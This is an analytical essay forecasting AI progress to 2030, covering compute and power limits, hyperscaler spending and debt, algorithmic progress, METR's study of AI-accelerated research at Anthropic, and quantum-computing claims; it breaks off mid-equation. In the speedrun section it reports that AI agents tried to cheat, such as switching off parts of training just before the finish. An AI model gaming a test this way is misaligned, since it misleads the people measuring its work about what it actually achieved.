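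At the rate Epoch AI assumed in 2024, a training run of 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP would take the equivalent of about 180 million H100s, nine times as many as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, one year's production would exceed that number well before 2030. But a developer would have to outbid other buyers for a large share of those chips, and somebody would have to pay for factories to expand at that pace.

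### Data, and delays inside one run

The supply of text limits compute less than it might seem. Under the usual rule for balancing model size against data, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so eight times as much compute needs only about three times as much data. A training run of 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP would need roughly 2 quadrillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and that images, video and audio could triple the data available. Developers can also train on the same text more than once.

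The estimate reaches 2 quadrillion tokens only if much of that material is good enough to use. The AI100 panel's warning that good new data is getting scarce suggests it may not be. Reinforcement learning has eased the problem since 2024 because models generate much of the material themselves, but developers now need many tasks whose results a program can check.

The last of the four limits is that a model learns in steps, and each step has to wait for the previous one to finish. Every step takes a minimum amount of time, because data has to pass through all the model's layers and back, with delays wherever chips exchange results. Developers can process more tokens in each step, but beyond a certain number the extra tokens help less and less. Epoch AI calculated that these delays would cap a training run at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. On the fivefold trend, the largest runs would reach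 the lower figure about five months after reaching 1.6 × 10³⁰.

Spreading a training run across several sites could limit growth sooner. Epoch AI estimated that the links between data centres could support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and the lower end of that range is well below the 2030 figure. Reinforcement learning helps too, since separate sites can generate attempts without constantly exchanging data. None of these constraints is likely to stop growth before 2030 if the power and chips are available and someone can pay for them.

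### What companies spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own much of the hardware that AI companies use. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 at more than $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January.

This spending now takes all the cash their businesses bring in. In the first nine months of 2026, the four spent $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion in cash from operations, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they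 took in during the third quarter. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, so the four combined were about $27 billion short. Like most quarterly accounts, these figures are unaudited.

Companies can borrow to cover a shortfall. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). It also reports a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the large cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. If that estimate covers the same four companies as the 2026 figure, spending would rise by about 60%. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so new computing capacity would roughly double. Even this upper estimate implies slower growth than the recent 2.5-fold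 increase.

Investors are getting nervous. The four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after they published their results. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, still plans to more than triple its investment, from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

### What customers pay

Demand has so far been strong enough to justify much of this spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand despite record spending, and the price of renting a GPU has risen by about 30% this year. In the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue rose by 103% and revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud service rose by 48%, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

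The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October for a stock market listing is the best evidence on an AI developer's own finances. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, down from 201%. The net loss of $80.7 billion is misleading because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge reflecting the company's rising value. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) adds that Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June. Half-year figures in such filings are normally unaudited.

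The figures for OpenAI are less reliable because it hasn't published a prospectus. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates from company statements and press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. A run rate scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year, and no auditor checks it. The two companies also count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share.

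If the industry spends $1 trillion a year on compute, and compute takes 55% of revenue, as it does at Anthropic, the industry needs about $1.8 trillion a year in revenue. According to an estimate cited by You and Bye, the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion. It would reach $1.8 trillion in two years if it tripled each year, a pace the leading companies have matched or exceeded since 2024. AI products may not have to earn the full $1.8 trillion, because some of the hardware also runs advertising, search and ordinary cloud services.

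Paying for further growth is much harder. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, keeping up fourfold growth would require total capital spending to more than double every year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. At Anthropic's ratio of revenue to spending, that would take about $15 trillion in revenue, more than a tenth of today's world economy. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth by then.

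The revenue growth of 2026 has two possible explanations, according to You and Bye. Coding agents became good enough for wide use around the end of 2025, so the jump may be a single wave of adoption, like the one that followed ChatGPT. Or each new level of capability may bring its own wave. If revenue kept tripling each year, it would match the size of the current world economy in about six years, so either growth will slow before then or AI will transform the economy.

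### Lenders who pay in advance

AI companies can borrow against future income to buy hardware before they have the revenue to pay for it. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI has identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for it.

Most of this debt pays for Google TPUs. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of this supported debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such support, is repaid last and pays 8.5%. Google similarly backs the debt for the data centres.

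Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. This is convincing for the next year or so, since investors lent even the unsupported part at a moderate premium, but less so for later years, because the arrangement relies on companies such as Google to carry the risk, and Google now spends more than it takes in. Lenders' confidence can also change quickly. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

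### When growth would slow, and by how much

The leading developers have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year until the end of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute. If they start at 20% and keep growing fourfold a year while the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it by spring 2029. Their growth would have to slow before then, because Google, Meta and others want chips too.

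Developers would therefore reach the limit on longer training runs and use up the world's spare capacity at roughly the same time, around 2028 or 2029. After that, training compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply of AI chips, which depends on how much companies can spend. Progress would continue even if spending stayed flat, because companies would keep adding chips for years and each new generation would be better than the last.

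Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which growth in time horizons slows in proportion to growth in compute, which gives a rough idea of the effect on capability. The table applies the model to a company whose compute has been growing fourfold a year.

| Compute growth per year | Horizon's doubling time, if now 4 months | If now 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (OpenAI until 2025) | 4 months | 7 months |
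| 3-fold (world stock in 2025) | 5 months | 9 months |
| 2.5-fold (recent chip sales) | 6 months | 11 months |
| 2-fold (implied by the 2027 spending estimate) | 8 months | 14 months |

If growth fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold at the start of 2029, the horizon would double four times instead of six by the end of 2030, and AI systems would take a year longer to reach the task length originally expected by then. Whitfill and colleagues, who started from the older seven-month trend, forecast much longer delays of four and seven years.

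An increase in the horizon's doubling time from four months to six would count as a clear slowdown under the growth forecast's wording, although the horizon would still grow fourfold a year. The slowdown could be smaller if AI systems speed up research, which the model doesn't account for.

### Slowing by choice

Companies may also slow down before they have to. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Amodei has also called for a slower pace because of the harm that advanced models could cause.

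A temporary pause has a limited effect on the long-run trend. If time horizons double every four months, a two-month pause puts a company half a doubling behind the trend but doesn't change its later growth rate. The company may recover some of the lost progress, because the chips it has ordered keep arriving during the pause and it can restart with more of them. To change the growth rate, developers would have to limit the size of their training runs year after year.

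The usual objection to slowing down is that a company doing so alone lets its rivals catch up, and SpaceX's plans for 2027 show that at least one rival intends to spend far more. Long contracts also make it harder to slow down. The Indian Express cites a New York Times count that puts Anthropic's agreements for chips, data centres and computing power over the coming decade at up to $807 billion, though some are conditional and the final cost could be lower. Anthropic owes its lease payments whether or not it trains new models. While demand exceeds supply, it can use idle training chips to serve customers, so a short pause in training would be fairly cheap. A long pause would be much more expensive, because Anthropic signed those contracts expecting revenue that may depend on better models.

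## Whether better algorithms and AI-run research can sustain the pace

Once growth in compute slows, AI capability can keep growing at its present pace only if developers get more out of each chip. They do that by finding better algorithms, and AI systems now help with the search. Whether this can make up for slower growth in compute depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and on whether AI speeds up the search enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

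### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result. If a 2024 model needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score and a 2025 model needed a third of that, algorithms improved threefold in a year. Published estimates range from about threefold to about 60-fold a year, which is equivalent to doubling every seven and a half months to every two months.

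The low figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is about 2.8-fold progress a year. The study measures only text prediction, so it leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

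The 60-fold figure comes from a rough analysis that Aaron Scher posted on LessWrong in 2025. Scher estimated how quickly developers can reduce the compute needed to match an existing benchmark result, which he calls catch-up progress. Small models catch up quickly partly because developers can train them on answers written by larger models, a technique called distillation. The compute used to train the larger model isn't counted in the smaller one's total. The growth forecast depends instead on frontier progress, which is how much a developer can improve on the best model with a given budget. Developers at the frontier have no larger model to distill from, so the 60-fold figure is a poor guide to frontier progress.

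The choice of starting point matters too. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho's results imply for 2012 to 2023. They removed innovations one at a time from small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. Together, the two gains come to less than 1.6-fold a year. Most of the rest came from switching from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The benefit of that switch grows with the size of the training run.

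A small difference in scaling exponents is enough to produce this effect. Suppose that error falls as compute to the power −0.05 for an old design and −0.06 for a new one, and that the two perform equally well at some small scale. At 100,000 times that scale, the old design needs 10 times as much compute to match the new one. At 10 billion times that scale, it needs 100 times as much. The measured gain has grown tenfold through scale alone, with no new invention.

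Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress therefore comes from growth in compute, and that part would shrink if compute stopped growing. Researchers can also learn less from small experiments, because a design that is very valuable in a large training run may show almost no benefit in a small one.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a simple equation for how research effort turns into better technology. Applied to AI, it is

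growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *A* is software efficiency (how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute), *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how much harder it gets to find improvements as the easy ones run out.

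If people do all the research and their effort grows by *n* percent a year, software efficiency eventually grows by about λ*n*/β percent a year, so progress stays exponential only as long as effort keeps growing exponentially.

If AI systems supply the effort, *R* grows along with *A*, because better software gives the company more and better AI researchers on the same chips. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

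growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ−β)

The outcome now depends on whether λ or β is larger. If λ exceeds β by 0.2, each doubling of *A* takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months, all the later ones together would take less than three and a half years, so the equation must break down before then and some physical limit take over. If λ is smaller than β by 0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the eleventh takes four times as long as the first. If the two are equal, growth is exponential at a constant rate.

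Researchers can't easily measure λ and β separately, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the effort behind it. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year, while chip density grew by about 35% a year. The ratio is therefore about 5. Epoch AI's estimates for software are much lower, at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision.

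The loop accelerates when the ratio is above 1, so one of these two software estimates implies acceleration and the other does not. Neither covers frontier language models, and the companies that build those models keep most of their data on research effort private.

### What limited compute does to the loop

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and better software doesn't make more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

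labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

where labour includes the work of both people and AI systems, and R&D compute is what a company uses for experiments. If AI multiplies only the labour, a doubling of *A* raises effective research effort by 2^0.55, or about 46%, instead of doubling it. The loop then accelerates only if λ/β is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The estimate for computer vision would pass the original test and fail this one.

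A loop that fails the test can still speed up progress a great deal. If the ratio is exactly 1, every 1% of extra software growth gives the company 1% more AI labour growth, which produces another 0.55% of software growth, then another 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.2%. Software would therefore end up improving at a steady 2.2 times its old rate, provided that hiring and R&D compute kept growing as before. Both a company in that position and one in the early stages of runaway growth would report that AI had doubled the speed of their research.

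The formula could overstate or understate how much AI labour helps. It assumes that a company can always replace some compute with more labour, although a researcher with no chips can't test an idea, however many ideas AI suggests. If compute is harder to replace than the formula assumes, extra AI labour will soon stop helping. But AI could also make experiments more productive by catching bugs before a run starts or by choosing which runs are worth doing.

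### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

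METR estimates that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR adds, in the passages Zvi quotes, that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

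The scores include three unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Because of these models, METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had given in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model.

METR's result also goes further than Anthropic's earlier statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two, and in September it still reported no sustained doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version of the August report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but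 considered an overall speed-up above two plausible.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year, if AI is plausibly the cause. Reaching it commits the company to stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed this threshold, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models.

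METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but don't explain why it has lasted. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though they see early signs of it doing so.

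Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the key evidence. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which outsiders would need to calculate λ/β for a frontier developer. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. During the investigation, one member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

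Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Naam calls it irresponsible for a company to withhold such evidence while announcing that AI will soon double its pace. Both points have merit, but because of the redactions, the 80% figure remains an expert opinion and the 1.9 figure is the only major number that outsiders can examine.

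### A jump or a steeper line

Toby Ord instead attributes part of the rise in Anthropic's scores to the training run for Claude Mythos Preview, which was much larger than those for its predecessors. Larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If he is right, Anthropic made 1.9 years' worth of progress in the past year, and about half a year of it came from the jump.

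Benjamin Todd had raised the same possibility in the spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he noted that the Mythos result was a single data point and might reflect an increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

The unreleased models make it less likely that there was only a jump. If Anthropic had gone back to its old pace after Mythos, the models it finished between July and October would have fallen well below METR's line, but they didn't. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. This fits the data quite well, with scores rising about 1.6 times as fast after the jump as before it. If the faster slope starts ten weeks after the jump, to allow time for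 Mythos to affect research, it is about 1.7 times the old one. These fits use too few models to establish which version is right.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which seems to conflict with Ord's explanation. But dprkay suggests both could be right, because Mythos may have used much more compute than the models released around it but only about as much as the long-run trend would predict. Anthropic's training compute would then have grown no faster than before over the whole period.

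When METR includes models from all developers, its estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic was behind and catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. Another is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so the comparison understates its progress. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the acceleration against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced that it was real.

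Progress can also accelerate without any feedback loop. Epoch AI linked the earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when AI did little of the research. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it includes most of that change. But a new training method developed by people could have caused another acceleration in late 2025.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores were only the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR does say the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR's judgment, but outsiders can't use it to choose between a speed-up of 1.4 and one of 2.

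### How much of the speed-up AI caused

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to argue that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

Capability depends on training compute as well as software. If the two used to contribute equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and R&D compute doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so labour has to rise further to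 maintain the pace. Cotra estimates that labour would have to speed up very roughly tenfold.

Informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff weakly support Cotra's tenfold figure. Users of the company's best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

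People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they expected 2.5-fold in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people's estimates of their productivity with AI can differ from the measured effect. The same month, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

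Cotra's calculation also assumes that R&D compute grew no faster than before. Tadepalli argues that this is unlikely, because a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute doesn't include the compute a company uses for experiments. When Tadepalli allows for a proportional increase in R&D compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

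A rough calculation with Greenblatt's formula suggests that labour would have to rise 7.4-fold for software progress to triple with no unusual growth in R&D compute. If R&D compute doubled relative to its trend, labour would have to rise only 4.2-fold.

Tadepalli's argument fits Imas and Garicano's analysis of spending and other inputs. Naam notes that this analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. Hiring may also have contributed. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, including one who considered it the biggest factor.

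AI can reasonably be credited with the past year's extra compute as well, because it made that compute useful enough for Anthropic to buy. The distinction between AI labour and R&D compute still matters for a forecast, because only AI labour grows with software efficiency. If about half the acceleration came from compute, Anthropic can repeat it only by expanding R&D compute just as quickly again, and the world's supply of chips will make that harder from around 2028.

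### The companies' measures of AI's share

Anthropic publishes several measures of how much of its research AI does. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, infers from a similar figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that code has not become wordier. If agents write three lines where a person would have written one, much of the eightfold increase is just longer code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his model.

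Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research led by Claude, with people supervising, rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August. Todd extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind its estimates, and a share can't keep multiplying as it approaches 100%.

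The share of tasks AI does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would finish only 1.33 times faster. To reach Cotra's tenfold speedup, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly. The figures are compatible only if AI also greatly speeds up the work that people still lead, as Anthropic's researchers told METR it does.

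At OpenAI, agents' success rates on research tasks have risen quickly, and so has the cost of using them. According to dprkay's reading of a graph OpenAI published, daily spending on AI tokens by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500. Even if OpenAI's real cost is a tenth of that, as dprkay guesses, OpenAI could afford only a few more doublings. Agents will have to become more efficient for AI labour to keep growing at this pace.

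### When AI works without people

METR's "expenditure horizon", introduced in July 2026, measures whether AI can do research by itself at a competitive price. METR gives AI agents and people the same research problem and compares the improvement each achieves for a given amount of money, counting labour, AI use and the compute for experiments. Agents usually do better with small budgets, and people with large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two achieve the same improvement.

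METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes through 82 recorded improvements. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that making training another 1% faster takes a person about 16 hours of work and costs roughly $2,500. Contributors spend most of that time on ideas that fail.

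Six AI models then worked on the already heavily optimised program, with up to $10,000 for each run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1% and 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project but considered most of them minor adjustments. Agents also tried to cheat several times, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. METR puts the total human effort in the contest at about $250,000, far above the agents' expenditure horizons.

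This result doesn't contradict the doubling at Anthropic, because the agents in the speedrun worked alone, while those at Anthropic work with researchers who can discard bad ideas early and pursue the good ones. The test also left out later models, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends. But full automation requires agents to make good choices with large budgets and no help, and the tested agents were far from being able to do that.

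In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loop was not yet self-sustaining. METR's November estimate shows a larger speed-up than Anthropic had reported by then, but it doesn't overturn the September finding. A loop with a ratio of 1 and limited compute can double the pace of software progress without ever producing runaway growth, so a doubling shows that AI is contributing a great deal but leaves open whether growth is self-sustaining.

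### What would distinguish a faster trend from a runaway one

Cotra and others worry that the speed-up might compound. Rodriguez says Anthropic might then make as much progress in six months as it has just made in a year. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, said METR's report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely.

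Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on AECI. If the speed of progress doubles once, the line becomes steeper and then stays straight, so growth is exponential again with half the old doubling time. If the acceleration compounds, the line keeps getting steeper. The table shows what each case would mean for the year to October 2027 if the time horizon had been doubling every eight months before the acceleration.

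| Explanation of the past year | Progress next year, in years at the old pace | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One-time jump, then the old pace | 1 | 2.8-fold |
| One-time doubling of speed | 2 | 8-fold |
| Compounding, with speed doubling every year | 4 | 64-fold |

A year of new scores should distinguish the last two. If METR's proportional uncertainty stays the same, a result of 2 would have an interval of about 1.6 to 2.9, and a result of 4 would have an interval of about 3.2 to 5.9. Slower compounding would take longer to detect. Scores from several developers would be more convincing than Anthropic's alone, because they would show whether the frontier was speeding up or one company was catching up.

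The scores wouldn't show what caused the change, so companies would also have to publish how quickly their R&D compute and research staff are growing. If progress stayed twice as fast while R&D compute grew at its old rate, AI labour would be the likely reason. If progress slowed whenever growth in R&D compute did, Tadepalli's explanation would look more plausible. Anthropic plans to publish an analysis of its speed, and including these two growth rates would be more useful to outsiders than another staff poll.

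METR thinks a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI would be extremely informative but hard to organise. Repeating the speedrun test with each new generation of models would be much easier. If the expenditure horizon rose from $3,300 to tens of thousands of dollars within a year, agents would be taking over the kind of research that people now have to direct. If it stayed in the low thousands while AECI kept rising, progress would still depend on how many good researchers a company has and how many experiments they can run.

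## The case that quantum computers will overtake AI chips

If AI progress depends on how many chips a company can buy and power, a machine that did the same computing with far fewer chips and far less electricity would change the forecast. Some people in the industry expect quantum computers to do this. The two most quoted claims come from Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, and Niccolo de Masi, who runs the quantum computing company IonQ.

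### What Gelsinger and de Masi said

Gelsinger gave his two-year forecast for quantum computing in a Financial Times interview in late 2025. Zuhair quotes the key passage in *"Quantum Computing Will Pop the AI Bubble," Claims Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger*. The interviewer, Michael Acton, contrasts the forecast with the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who expects quantum computing to take two decades to go mainstream. Gelsinger thinks a quantum breakthrough could burst the AI bubble, and Acton adds that he is convinced GPUs "will start getting displaced by the end of the decade".

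The claim that quantum computers will displace GPUs comes from Zuhair's headline and summary, not from Acton. Gelsinger's other interviews suggest a different replacement. He told WIRED in July 2026 that his job was to make AI 10,000 times better, and that this would happen "on chips that don't look like today's GPUs". The companies he named, d-Matrix, Fractile and Cerebras, make conventional AI chips with new memory designs. In More Than Moore's *An Interview with Pat Gelsinger (2026)* (2026), he returns to his "trinity" of conventional, AI and quantum computing, and leaves AI's data-heavy arithmetic to AI chips. He therefore probably expects better AI chips to replace GPUs while quantum computers take on new work.

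De Masi made a more direct claim when he spoke to Bloomberg about IonQ's purchase of another quantum company, Oxford Ionics. He expected the purchase to help IonQ build a chip with 10,000 qubits. According to Zuhair, in *IonQ's CEO Claims That Their Quantum Chips Will Make Classical GPUs*, de Masi said that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs would "look outdated" by 2027 and that the new chip would "wipe the floor with every supercomputer that exists on Earth".

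IonQ's current schedule makes that unlikely. The company plans to deliver a 256-qubit system to customers in 2027, according to *IonQ Launches Superion 256 Quantum Computing Platform* (2026), a press release in The Quantum Insider. It expects the technology for its 10,000-qubit machine to work in its own laboratory that year and to be ready for sale in 2028. De Masi has also described a less dramatic future for AI, in which GPUs and quantum algorithms end up "working together", as he told The Korea Daily in May 2026 for *IonQ CEO says quantum computing will reshape AI and national security*.

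Both men would profit if investors believed them. Gelsinger is a general partner at Playground Global, a venture capital firm with $1.7 billion in assets according to London Tech Week's *Pat Gelsinger*. Its investments include the quantum computing company PsiQuantum and several makers of AI hardware. When Gelsinger criticised the economics of AI infrastructure, analysts at Jon Peddie Research agreed with much of his diagnosis but noted that he was "talking his book". De Masi runs a listed company that he valued at about $26 billion in May, and he hopes it will grow 10 or even 100 times larger. Huang has the opposite interest, because Nvidia sells most of the chips that a quantum computer would have to replace. These interests are a reason to judge each forecast by the argument behind it, though they don't make any of the forecasts wrong.

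### The argument in four premises

Neither man has published a full argument that quantum computers will replace AI chips. The usual case, put together from what they and other supporters say, has four premises:

1. Conventional AI is running into limits on energy and cost.
2. Describing the state of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, so every extra qubit doubles a quantum computer's power.
3. AI consists largely of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and researchers know quantum algorithms that solve some problems in linear algebra exponentially faster.
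4. Quantum hardware is improving very fast.

Supporters conclude that quantum computers will soon train and run AI models better than GPUs can.

Energy and cost do limit AI's growth, though AI companies have so far expanded faster than many forecasters expected. But a shortage of electricity favours any more efficient machine, quantum or not. Gelsinger told WIRED that some new conventional designs would be 10 to 100 times better than current hardware, so that one gigawatt would do the work of ten. Another Playground company, Snowcap, is developing superconducting circuits that process ordinary bits, and Gelsinger hopes they will eventually make AI inference 1,000 times more energy-efficient. A quantum computer would have to beat these designs as well as today's GPUs.

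### Why 2ⁿ numbers don't give 2ⁿ times the power

De Masi uses the doubling argument to explain IonQ's prospects to business leaders. In March 2026, he told Edgecliffe-Johnson that conventional computing doubles every two years under Moore's law, whereas "our machine moves forward by a factor of two every logical qubit" (*Why CEOs should care about the quantum 'space race'*, 2026).

A complete description of 300 entangled qubits takes 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No ordinary computer could store that many amplitudes, because the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

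But the size of a description is a poor measure of computing power. Describing 300 tossed and covered coins also takes about 2³⁰⁰ numbers if the coins can influence one another, one probability for each pattern of heads and tails, yet the coins don't do 2³⁰⁰ calculations. Qubits can do more than coins only because of interference.

Nor can anyone read out the amplitudes, since measuring 300 qubits gives only 300 bits, enough for about 37 letters of plain text. In 1973, the mathematician Alexander Holevo proved that no cleverer measurement can get around this. Suppose that a sender picks message *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and encodes it in a quantum state ρᵢ. Whatever measurement the receiver chooses, the information gained, *I*, obeys

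*I* ≤ *S*(ρ) − Σ *p*ᵢ *S*(ρᵢ)

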